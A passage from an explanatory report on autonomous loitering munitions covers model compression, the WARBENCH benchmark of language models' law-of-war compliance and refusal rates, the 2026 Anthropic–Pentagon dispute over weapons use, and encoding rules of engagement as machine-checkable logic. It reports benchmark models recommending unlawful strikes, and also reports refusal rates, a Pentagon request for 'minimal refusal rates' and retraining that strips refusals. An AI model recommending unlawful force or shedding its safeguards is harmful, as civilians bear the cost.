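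Engineers often quantize the intermediate results too, which are the values the model calculates for each picture. They cannot know their range in advance, so they run sample pictures through the model and record the highest and lowest values. If all the samples show summer daylight, a snow scene may produce values outside that range, and the software cuts these off at the limit.

Other methods change the model itself. In pruning, engineers delete parameters or whole blocks that seem to contribute little. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, so it can also pick up the large model's mistakes. After compressing a model, they often train it a little more to recover some of the lost accuracy.

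### What compression can change without anyone noticing

The small drop in average accuracy that manufacturers like to report after compressing a model can hide a much larger drop for one class of object. Suppose a test set contains 900 lorries and 100 ambulances. The original model labels 950 of the 1,000 correctly, and the compressed one 940. If all ten new mistakes are ambulances, accuracy falls by one percentage point overall but by ten points for ambulances. A reviewer should ask for results by class, especially for the civilian objects that most resemble the target.

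The scores can also shift while the labels stay the same. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often its labels are right, so that about 90% of the objects it scores at 0.9 are labelled correctly. Suppose the weapon may attack anything that scores above 0.80 as a radar vehicle, and a civilian lorry scored 0.78 on the original model. If rounding in the compressed model raises that score to 0.81, the lorry becomes a target although nobody has changed a rule. An accuracy test that only checks whether the top label is right may miss this. Engineers therefore have to check the calibration and choose the threshold on the compressed model.

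Rounding matters most when the model could easily put an object in either of two classes, which happens more often with fog, snow or an odd camera angle. The compressed model can therefore fail on bad pictures even if it does well on clear ones and the original model does well on bad ones. Only a test of the compressed model on bad pictures would show this.

### WARBENCH: a legal test of large and small language models

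Published figures on compression and the law of war come from tests of language models. *WARBENCH*, a test that Li, Wang and colleagues released in March 2026, gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The researchers replaced the names of countries and places and removed scenarios that a model seemed to have memorised. Each scenario describes a tactical situation in text, with legal obstacles such as human shields or a protected building beside a military objective, and the model recommends a course of action.

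Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, which three language models used to judge the answers by majority vote. The compliance score is how often the tested model recommended something lawful when a legal constraint applied. Li and colleagues also recorded how often the model mentioned the constraint and how often it refused to answer.

| Model | Constraints identified | Compliance | Refusals |
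|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The last three are small models for edge computers, with 3 to 4 billion parameters each. The six large ones ran in data centres. Compliance correlates closely with how well a model identifies the constraints, and Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happen because the model fails to identify a rule that applies. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. The large ones made subtler mistakes, for instance in weighing proportionality. Across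 all nine models, disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27%.

Refusals were a poor sign of legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied with the law less often when it did answer. Refusal rates also depend heavily on what people ask. Defense One reports on a paper, co-written by a developer named Saltsman, in which agents built on well-known language models rejected military commands about 98% of the time, compared with a high of 18.4% in WARBENCH. Saltsman's start-up builds its own military models, so it has an interest in the higher figure.

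Li and colleagues then ran the three small models on a gaming laptop at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision. Decision quality in the next table is a score from 0 to 1 for tactics, including timing and the use of forces.

| Model | Bits | Compliance | Decision quality | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 16 | 35.0% | 0.22 | 28.5 s |
| | 8 | 23.5% | 0.18 | 22.1 s |
| | 4 | 12.0% | 0.12 | 18.4 s |
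| Qwen3.5-4B | 16 | 38.5% | 0.19 | 31.2 s |
| | 8 | 27.0% | 0.18 | 24.5 s |
| | 4 | 14.5% | 0.15 | 20.3 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 31.0% | 0.17 | 26.8 s |
| | 8 | 19.0% | 0.15 | 20.4 s |
| | 4 | 7.5% | 0.10 | 17.1 s |

At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B kept about a quarter of its compliance score and somewhat more than half of its decision quality. Li and colleagues infer that compression erodes legal restraint faster than general ability. The figures fit this, but the two scores use different scales, and a model that can't produce a coherent answer is also unlikely to produce a lawful one. They describe the damage as a cliff at 4 bits. That description fits decision quality better than compliance, which fell by about 12 percentage points at each step, including from 16 to 8 bits. The drop at 8 bits is surprising because 8-bit storage usually lowers language models' scores on general tests very little.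 Somebody should repeat the measurement before relying on it.

Compression did not make the models fast enough either. The 4-bit versions met the five-second limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios. The quantization software stores numbers in 4 bits but converts them back before calculating, which may be why cutting memory to a quarter did not cut the time by as much. Writing out its reasoning first raised the compliance of Qwen3.5-4B at full precision from 38.5% to 42.4%, but this takes longer, and the model already needed half a minute per answer.

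WARBENCH tests models on written planning problems, but the fictional munition carries a detector, so none of these scores describes it. The laptop's graphics chip draws about 150 watts, more than twice as much as the most power-hungry Jetson Orin module, so the models might well run more slowly on a small airframe. Two of the three small models date from 2024, and developers have since released better ones of similar size, so newer small models could score higher.

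The judges were among the nine models tested. They agreed with human experts on 23 to 25 of 27 sampled scenarios. Errors at that rate cannot explain the gap between 92% and 31%, but they could change the order of two models a few points apart.

### What the weapon loses with its link

The first loss is fresh intelligence, which people or other software, rather than the detector, used to move a boundary or call off the attack.

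An on-board language model could use intelligence reports, but they would be old and incomplete. Li and colleagues tested the effect of missing information by deleting sentences from their scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 for decision quality with the full text, 0.74 with 40% of it missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. The models did not generally become more cautious or ask for clarification. They relied on the simple facts that remained, such as troop numbers, even when the deleted sentences had been about nearby civilians. A small model would start from a much lower score and, without a link, could not ask anyone for the missing information.

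The weapon also stops receiving model updates. This hardly matters in an hour-long flight, but it can matter a lot for a mine on the seabed or for munitions stored for months without a connection. In that time, the manufacturer may have discovered that the model confuses a type of ambulance with a target. Updates are also risky, because each one replaces the model that the reviewer approved. Before launch, someone has to check that the version on board is approved and has no faults that the manufacturer has since found.

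Some systems may also refer difficult cases to a larger model in a data centre, or to a person. Suppose the munition's detector reports 200 vehicles in the 55 minutes without a link, and ten of them score in the uncertain range that the software would normally refer. If the software rejects all ten, the commander may lose some targets. If it relies on the on-board score, the ten hardest cases get no second check. The reviewer should find out which the software does, and the tester should measure the weapon's error rate with the larger model switched off.

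Armed forces are trying to bring some of this computing closer. *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (Tucker, 2026) reports on the US Marine Corps' interest in networks that work when the cloud is out of reach. *Anduril and Amazon's mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing to the front line* (Novelly, 2026) describes a weapons maker and a cloud company's plan for mobile data centres. A drone that has lost contact with its operator and the wider internet might still reach a large model on a lorry a few kilometres away.

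### The dispute over keeping frontier models off weapons

Where a model runs became a political question in February 2026. A handful of companies supply frontier models, the most capable language models of their time. The Pentagon had signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four contracts name "autonomous systems" among the areas in which the companies would help refine their models.

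The Pentagon wanted to widen these deals and asked for the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued on 26 February that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He accepted partly autonomous ones like those in Ukraine and conceded that full autonomy might one day prove critical. Lawfare observed that Anthropic had defined "lethal autonomous warfare", the term in its usage policy, with only modest precision.

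Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limit. Toh and Mullins (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, concluded that the military's rules and policies could not rest with one supplier. Michael also said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to terms that Anthropic resisted, The Republic reported.

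During Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon, someone suggested keeping the company's models in the cloud and out of the weapons, so that they could analyse intelligence before an operation without making decisions to kill. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* gives the company's reasons for refusing, citing a source familiar with the negotiations. Anthropic regarded the boundary between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient". Networks can connect drones to one another and to data centres, and armed forces will want to keep that connection because larger models make the drones more capable. The source, as quoted by Hvylya, added that if a model makes battlefield decisions, it makes little ethical difference that its server is in Virginia.

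OpenAI accepted a very similar arrangement within hours. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes a cloud-only deployment. OpenAI runs its own safety software around the model, keeps its security-cleared staff involved, and does not put its models on edge devices. The company argued that the contract could not lead to fully autonomous weapons, "as this would require edge deployment".

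The contract's wording is narrower than that summary. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve each target. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, also finds the word "direct" loose. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, Shoker reads the wording as allowing a model to form part of an autonomous weapon as long as the model does not make the final decision.

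OpenAI says the contract locks in today's standards even if the policy later changes, and the clause cites the January 2023 directive by date. If the Pentagon finishes updating the directive, a lawyer may have to apply the old version to the contract and the new one to the weapon. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, Anthropic wanted its exceptions to hold whether or not the government considered a use legal, while OpenAI's contract permits uses that comply with the law and Pentagon policy.

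Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" on 27 February and ordered military contractors to stop doing business with it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation and blocked the order to contractors. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by then. In late October, Toh and Mullins still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement.

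*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) published a Pentagon contract document that asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that it had rejected this language in a draft and that the final contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation within hours.

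### The same arguments when there is no link

OpenAI's terms have some effect on a weapon that has lost contact, because a model in a data centre cannot pick a target for a munition it can't reach. But the claim that fully autonomous weapons require edge deployment holds only for weapons that must work without a link. The US definition depends on whether an operator has to intervene, not on where the computer is. A drone that took its targets from a cloud model, with nobody approving them, would be autonomous while the connection lasted.

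A cloud model may also have contributed to the mission before the link failed. If it proposed the search square or ranked the likely hiding places at minute 0, the munition keeps using that output, and nobody can correct mistakes in it after minute 5. Contract terms that cover only where the model runs would not address this. A reviewer can ask which of the files on board came from a language model and who checked them.

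Anthropic's gradient describes a connected force well, but a weapon that can reach no other computer is at the far end of it, where only the on-board model counts. The argument applies again if the weapon can still reach a mobile data centre, and cloud-only terms then need to define whether a server on a lorry near the front counts as cloud. If a better connection makes a weapon more capable, as the gradient implies, trials with a good link will overstate how well the weapon performs after losing contact.

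Amodei's argument about reliability is stronger when a language model has to run without a link. If frontier models in a data centre are not reliable enough, a compressed model with a thirtieth of the parameters is unlikely to be, and WARBENCH also suggests this. The argument doesn't apply to detectors, which Amodei was not discussing. Judging whether a detector is good enough for one class of radar vehicle in one area requires tests of that detector.

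The Pentagon worries about depending on a supplier, and the majority in the Washington appeals court took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. A supplier can cut off a cloud service, but it cannot switch off a model on a munition that has no link. Any refusals the supplier trained into the model would remain, however. If the weapon carries a language model, its state transition matrix should therefore show what happens after a refusal or an unusable answer, just as it shows what happens after a lost signal. A detector does not refuse requests, so asking for fewer refusals would not change it.

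According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's agreement reflects the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force". This principle alone would not rule out the fictional weapon, since its commander is responsible for the launch.

### Open-weight models and the limits of supplier control

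Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download the models, change them and run them offline. OpenAI has released some. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) cites reporting that the US military and its contractors are interested in them for secure offline use. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model has about 20 billion parameters, which take up about 10 gigabytes at 4 bits each and would fit on the larger edge modules. OpenAI's February terms describe a service the company runs in the cloud, so on their face they don't apply to a copy a contractor has downloaded.

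Most of the safeguards OpenAI listed don't apply to such a copy. The company can't monitor how people use it, update its safety software or withdraw it, and further training can remove its refusals. The remaining safeguard is the licence, which a developer can enforce only in court and after learning of a breach. Object detectors have also been freely available for years, so someone could build the fictional munition without any frontier company's consent.

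Open weights let testers examine the exact file the weapon will use, run it as often as they like and confirm that nobody has altered it since. A cloud service that changes from month to month doesn't allow this. But the original developer may know nothing about the version in the weapon, so the force that loads it has to record which file it started from, who retrained or compressed that file, and which tests the finished version passed on the weapon's own computer.

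## Write the rules of engagement as conditions a machine can check

Commanders and their lawyers write rules of engagement for people, who fill the gaps with training and common sense. A munition that has lost contact can apply a rule only if someone has encoded it as a constraint that the software can check using the munition's sensors, clock and stored data. Some rules can be encoded almost unchanged, but others lose most of their meaning in the process.

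### Sort the rules by what it takes to check them

Suppose the commander in the fictional case has to follow nine rules.

| Rule | What the software would have to know | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only inside the square | Its own position | Measurement |
| Attack only in the first 60 minutes | The time since launch | Measurement |
| Make no more than two attacks in the square, counting those by other weapons | What the other weapons have done | Measurement and a link |
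| Attack only the approved class of radar vehicle | What the object is | Classifier |
| Do not attack within 200 metres of a clinic, an ambulance or a civilian | Where the clinics are, and what else is nearby | Map for the clinics, classifier for the rest |
| Stop if the commander orders it | Whether the commander has ordered it | A link |
| Do not attack a crew that is surrendering | What people mean by their actions | Interpretation |
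| Attack any other vehicle only if it shows hostile intent | What its crew is about to do | Interpretation |
| Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | Who would suffer, and what the attack is worth | Interpretation |

Computers are best at applying rules that need only a measurement, but instruments have errors. If jamming has left the munition's position uncertain by up to 500 metres, and its best estimate is 400 metres inside the boundary, it could be outside. Engineers can allow for this by letting it attack only when its estimated position is at least 500 metres inside, which shrinks the square where it can attack from 100 square kilometres to 81. Without a link, the munition also can't count attacks by other weapons, so the commander would have to divide the limit of two attacks among the weapons before launch.

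When a munition uses a classifier, the rule "attack only radar vehicles" becomes "attack only objects that the model scores at 0.80 or more as radar vehicles". The munition can follow this encoded rule exactly and still attack something that isn't a radar vehicle, because the rule tests the model's output and the model can be wrong.

No sensor reading corresponds to surrender, hostile intent or excessive harm. A soldier running towards a radar vehicle may want to switch it on or drive it to safety, but the run looks the same on camera. Engineers can program a substitute rule, such as holding fire when the camera detects raised hands. That may save some lives, but a crew inside a closed cabin can't trigger it.

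If the software can't check a rule, the effect of leaving it out depends on whether the rule permits or forbids force. Leaving out the hostile-intent rule, which permits force, does no legal harm because it makes the munition stricter than its orders. Without the rules on surrender and excessive harm, which forbid force, the munition could make attacks that its orders prohibit. For every prohibition that the software can't check, a reviewer should ask what takes its place, such as a search area without civilians or a type of radar that works without a crew.

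### Rules about time and rules about duty

Ordinary language is often ambiguous, so engineers write rules in formal languages. Temporal logic is a language for rules about order and time. It adds words such as "always", "next", "until" and "eventually" to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if". With a square box for "always", the rule about the search area is:

□(attack → inside)

One such rule is that, at every moment of the flight, the munition attacks only if it is inside the square. Basic temporal logic counts steps, not seconds, but extended versions can express deadlines. Deadlines matter because a munition required only to disarm "eventually" could do so next year, and no observer could ever catch it breaking the rule.

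A temporal formula describes what happens on a flight. If the munition attacks outside the square, the formula is false for that flight, and it contains nothing about what the munition should do next. Shea-Blymyer (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, argues that temporal logic alone is unsuitable for reasoning about obligations. Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, has operators for them. With O for "it is obligatory that", a rule for a munition that has strayed is:

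outside → O(disarm)

Deontic logic has its own difficulties. Furbach and Schon (2014), in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, analyse a well-known set of four sentences about a thief that seem sensible but contradict each other. The same problem can arise with the munition:

1. It ought not to leave the square.
2. If it leaves, it ought to disarm.
3. It ought to be the case that if it does not leave, it does not disarm.
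4. It has left.

Sentences 2 and 4 together imply that the munition ought to disarm. Sentences 1 and 3 together imply that it ought not to, because it ought to have stayed inside, and a munition that does as it ought does not disarm. Furbach and Schon gave the version about the thief to an automatic theorem prover, which found the contradiction. A human reader would hardly notice it, because sentence 3 is obviously meant for munitions that have stayed inside. If engineers write sentence 3 as "if it does not leave, it ought not to disarm", the condition stands outside the "ought" and the contradiction disappears.

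*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that standard deontic logic has many such paradoxes and that few working software tools exist for any version of it. Roboticists have more practical notations, such as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. The version in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) lets an author limit a group of rules to one situation, such as a hospital or night-time, and attach a deadline and a fallback to a duty. A SLEEC-style rule for a munition without a link might be "regain contact within two minutes, otherwise return". The "otherwise" covers the case that caused the problem above, where the machine has already failed to do its duty.

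### What it took to formalise traffic law

Traffic law is the best-developed comparison, because it is public, courts interpret it constantly, and makers of self-driving cars need it in a form that software can check. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translated part of the German road code into temporal logic. They wrote each rule as "always, if the premise holds, then the conclusion holds", and added each exception to the premise with "not" in front of it.

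The traffic rule "Only overtake on the left" shows how much work this takes. The code makes exceptions for lanes that branch off, acceleration lanes, deceleration lanes, dense traffic and built-up areas, but the built-up area exception does not apply on motorways. The premise must therefore include the condition "not in a built-up area, or on a motorway". If a programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place, the ban applies on every motorway, even in dense traffic.

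Many terms in the traffic code had no exact meaning. The code never defines overtaking, so Esterle and colleagues relied on a 1968 court decision that passing another vehicle is enough. A driver who overtakes must be "substantially" faster, and another court had set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for lorries. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for those too. They found no usable value for "dense traffic", so they defined it themselves as at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres.

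They also found two rules that conflict. Traffic on a motorway has right of way over traffic joining it, but where a lane ends, drivers must take turns merging. The code does not make either rule an exception to the other. Human drivers usually work this out among themselves, but the researchers could only recommend that lawmakers clarify the code.

Esterle and colleagues then checked their formulas against recordings of real traffic in Germany and China, which exposed errors in their definitions. After they corrected these errors, about one lane change in four still broke the rule on keeping a safe distance from the vehicle behind. Either drivers often break the law or the formula is stricter than the law in practice, and we can't tell which from the recordings.

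All this covered only a few rules for roads with separate carriageways, without pedestrians, cyclists or poor visibility. Five years later, Manas, Keser and Knoll surveyed the field in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) and found that most research still dealt with only a subset of the rules. They call encoding even one jurisdiction's full traffic code "daunting".

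Rules of engagement are shorter than a road code, so there is less to formalize. But many are secret, they can change from one operation to the next, and courts seldom rule on what their terms mean. Armed forces also rarely publish recordings of attacks that engineers could use to check a formula. In one method from the survey that could work well here, legal experts write rules in a restricted form of English, and software converts each sentence into logic in a fixed way. A military lawyer could then read the same rule that the munition will check.

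### Permission to attack as a list of conditions

For the fictional munition, engineers might encode the checkable rules as a conjunction, a list of conditions joined by "and":

permission = inside ∧ in time ∧ right class ∧ clear ∧ not withdrawn

"Clear" means no clinic, ambulance or civilian is within 200 metres of the target. "Not withdrawn" means the commander has not called off the attack. The formula has no term for surrender or excessive harm, so meeting every condition shows only that the attack satisfies the rules a machine can check.

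Each condition can be true, false or unknown. Permission is false if any condition is false, true if all are true, and unknown otherwise. The software needs a further rule for what to do when permission is unknown.

Two of the conditions are easy to write badly. One is "not withdrawn", which engineers might encode as "no abort order received". Suppose the link fails at minute 5, a ceasefire begins at minute 12, and the commander immediately sends an abort order. The order never arrives, so "no abort order received" is still true at minute 60, but the condition no longer protects anyone.

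A better version of the condition also checks whether an order could have arrived. It is false if the munition has received an abort order. Otherwise, it is true if the munition has received a valid signal from the operator within the last ten seconds, and unknown if it hasn't. Ten seconds after the link fails, the condition changes from true to unknown.

The other mistake is to encode "clear" as "no civilian detected". Suppose there is a 30% chance that a civilian is near the vehicle, and the detector finds 80% of the people who are there and never reports anyone who isn't. If it reports nobody, the chance that somebody is there falls to about 8%. Under trees or in houses, the detector might find only 20% of people. An empty result would then be very weak evidence, lowering the chance only from 30% to about 26%.

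The camera may not have covered the whole area. An image that covers 200 metres by 112 metres shows less than a fifth of a circle with a 200-metre radius. "Clear" should therefore be true only if the camera has recently covered the whole circle in enough detail to show a person, and it should stay unknown where trees or roofs block the view.

### The default for "unknown" decides the outcome

The table shows what the munition does in five situations, depending on whether the software counts "unknown" as false or true. In all five, the munition is inside the square and has found the right class of vehicle.

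| Situation | In time | Clear | Not withdrawn | Unknown counts as false | Unknown counts as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 4, link working, vehicle in an open field | True | True | True | Attacks | Attacks |
| Minute 20, no link, vehicle in an open field | True | True | Unknown | Holds fire | Attacks |
| Minute 20, no link, vehicle beside a wood | True | Unknown | Unknown | Holds fire | Attacks |
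| Minute 20, no link, ambulance beside the vehicle | True | False | Unknown | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Minute 61, no link, vehicle in an open field | False | True | Unknown | Holds fire | Holds fire |

In the second and third rows, the default alone determines whether the munition attacks. It also determines whether a munition that loses its link waits for contact or keeps selecting targets within the class. A reviewer who reads only the five conditions would not know which setting applies.

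Engineers can set a separate default for each condition. A commander who wants the munition to keep attacking without a link could let it proceed when "not withdrawn" is unknown but make it hold fire when "clear" is unknown. It would then attack in the open field but not attack the vehicle beside the wood. The commander would have explicitly accepted before launch that no ceasefire can stop it.

Some software has no value for "unknown". If a program stores the number of civilians in view as 0 when the camera has failed, a rule that uses the number treats the scene as empty. A threshold can have a similar effect, because it turns an uncertain score into a yes or no before any rule uses it. A tester can check for this by covering the camera and seeing what value each condition takes.

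American policy comes close to setting a default. Under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon that can't stay within its limits on time, area and other relevant "environmental and operational constraints" must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The wording leaves open what a weapon should do if it can't tell whether it is within those limits.

A munition that holds fire whenever it can't settle a condition will pass up many lawful targets, and its users will want to loosen the defaults. If it can settle each of the five conditions nine times out of ten, independently of the others, it can settle all five only 59% of the time. Holding fire can do much more harm when the weapon defends people. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019) imagines an American destroyer whose crew has set its defences to require permission before firing, as is usual in peacetime.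 Missiles arrive within five seconds of the alarm and hit the ship. The story is fiction, but it shows why one default can't suit every weapon. If a loitering munition with no crew holds fire, its users lose a chance to strike and perhaps the munition, although troops who were counting on the strike may suffer too.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes AULA, which would run rules of engagement as executable clauses. For some kinds of attack, it would authorise force only if every designated officer's separate legal check allows it.

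### Doctrine statements in the Aegis system

Warships have used machine-executed rules for decades. Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system for ships, runs if-then rules called doctrine statements, which the crew sets up and switches on. If a radar track meets a rule's conditions, the system labels the track, alerts an operator or engages it, as the rule specifies.

The conditions are mostly measurements. Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that works for the Navy, describes the identification doctrine of a related network that lets ships combine their radar data. The doctrine uses a track's speed, its position relative to borders and airways, and its reply to an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An invented example would be to label a track as a suspected enemy if it is approaching fast, is outside every civil airway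 and gives no valid IFF reply.

People can adjust these rules to the situation. A US Navy specification for manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, mentions a "doctrine management function" that lets people manually enter doctrine to adjust and select a combat system's automatic reactions. Aegis crews can therefore use strict rules near a busy airport and looser ones in a battle on the open ocean.

CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* describes defending ships at sea as a use of autonomy with relatively little risk to bystanders. This is generally fair, although in 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Aegis is also an easier case than the munition, because its crew is on board and can switch off a statement that is producing bad results. The munition applies statements written before launch,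 and does so over land, where it has to rely heavily on a camera.

### Patriot in 2003: the crew obeyed the rule and the label was wrong

Late on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The screen showed such a missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

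The crew had obeyed their rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". In simplified form, the rule was "if an anti-radiation missile is attacking the battery, the crew may fire". That rule is reasonable, but its premise was false because the aircraft was not a missile.

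The British inquiry found that one reason for the wrong label was the very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Engineers had based them on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. A reviewer can likewise ask whether the munition's target profile covers every vehicle of a given kind in the world or only those the enemy is known to have.

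Patriot also treated the missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so missing information became evidence for attacking. The aircraft's crew did not know its IFF was faulty, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft could answer.

Poor communications made the mistake more likely. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had to reach its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the track as friendly. It also found that if the crew, who had about a minute to decide, had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A rule that required the label to stay the same for a certain time before firing might have saved the aircraft,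 but would also have given a real missile longer to hit the battery.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how people worked with the system, reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements in that phase of the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and two were against friendly aircraft: the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that Patriot had classified as a ballistic missile. Tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but its developers had not fully fixed the problem, and operators' training did not cover it.

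The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In this war the batteries faced nine missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The same criteria might have caused no accident in a war with many missiles and few friendly aircraft, so whoever approves a set of rules should approve the conditions for using them as well as their wording.

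CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) points out that a person had to approve each engagement. The operator saw a symbol rather than the aircraft and accepted the wrong classification, so human approval added little. With the fictional munition, nobody would see even a symbol after minute 5. CNAS also observes that thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake, whereas a fault in an autonomous weapon can affect every copy at once. If an encoded rule is wrong, every munition that carries it will make the same error.

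### When rules conflict or have exceptions

Rules that only forbid things can't conflict as long as the machine can obey them all by doing nothing. A munition in the air doesn't have that option, because it will run out of fuel and come down. Suppose it must stay inside the square and never come down within 200 metres of a building. If it runs low on fuel over a town at the edge of the square, it may have to break one of those rules.

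Engineers of self-driving cars handle such cases with what Manas and colleagues call a "rulebook", a ranking that determines which rule gives way. A car may cross a solid line to avoid hitting someone, because avoiding a collision ranks higher. For the munition, avoiding buildings would normally rank above staying inside the square. But a government might want the opposite if the edge of the square is the border of a neutral country, so commanders and their lawyers should decide the ranking, rather than a programmer alone. Mission success should not rank above any rule that comes from the law of war, because the law doesn't allow breaking those rules to complete a mission.

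Engineers can leave an exception out of the software only if it permits force. Suppose the rule against attacking near a clinic has the exception "unless enemy troops are firing from it". Software can't reliably judge this, so engineers can omit the exception, and the munition will be stricter than its orders. But if the rule is "attack radar vehicles, except those displaying a red cross", the exception limits force and has to stay, so the reviewer needs to know how well the camera can see a red cross.

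### Turn legal and ethical questions into "shall" requirements

A contractor builds what the contract requires, and military contracts express requirements with the word "shall". Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy, tried to make ethical principles usable in such contracts. They extracted 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. After removing duplicates and anything unsuitable, they had 565 left, each phrased as a question that an engineer can turn into a "shall" statement and a commander can use as a checklist item.

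Stumborg and colleagues deleted concerns that nobody could measure, test or otherwise act on, so a weapon could satisfy the whole list and still fail on something that is hard to measure. But they were right not to judge a concern's importance by how often it came up. Only two of their documents mentioned whether a system can recognise surrender, though they consider this clearly important in many situations.

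The questions raised by the fictional munition could become requirements like these:

| Question | Requirement that a tester can check |
|---|---|
| Can the commander still stop it? | If no valid signal has arrived for ten seconds, the software shall set "not withdrawn" to unknown. |
| Will it attack when it can't see who is nearby? | The software shall set "clear" to true only if the camera has covered the whole 200-metre circle in the last five seconds in enough detail to show a person. |
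| Could it attack outside the square? | The software shall hold fire whenever the possible position error is larger than the distance to the boundary. |
| Will it spare a crew that surrenders? | The software shall hold fire whenever it detects a person outside the vehicle. |

The munition's software can't judge whether a crew is surrendering, so the last requirement replaces that judgement with a stricter rule that a tester can check. The rule would protect a crew that climbs out with raised hands, as long as the detector finds them, but not a crew that stays inside.

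American programme managers divide requirements into thresholds, which the system must meet, and objectives, which are desirable if there is money and time. If a system can't meet a threshold, the managers must find more resources, relax the requirement and accept the risk, or stop the programme. Stumborg and colleagues point out that any remaining risk passes to the commanders who receive the weapon. A reviewer should therefore check which requirements about civilians and surrender ended up as objectives rather than thresholds, and whether anyone has told the commanders.

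Showing that the munition meets all four requirements would verify it against its specification. Validation would also have to show that 200 metres, ten seconds and a score of 0.80 are the right numbers. A court supplied the number for lorries overtaking on German roads, but someone has to choose each of the munition's numbers, and the file should record who chose it and why.

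## Choose what enforces the rules on board and learn what can be proved

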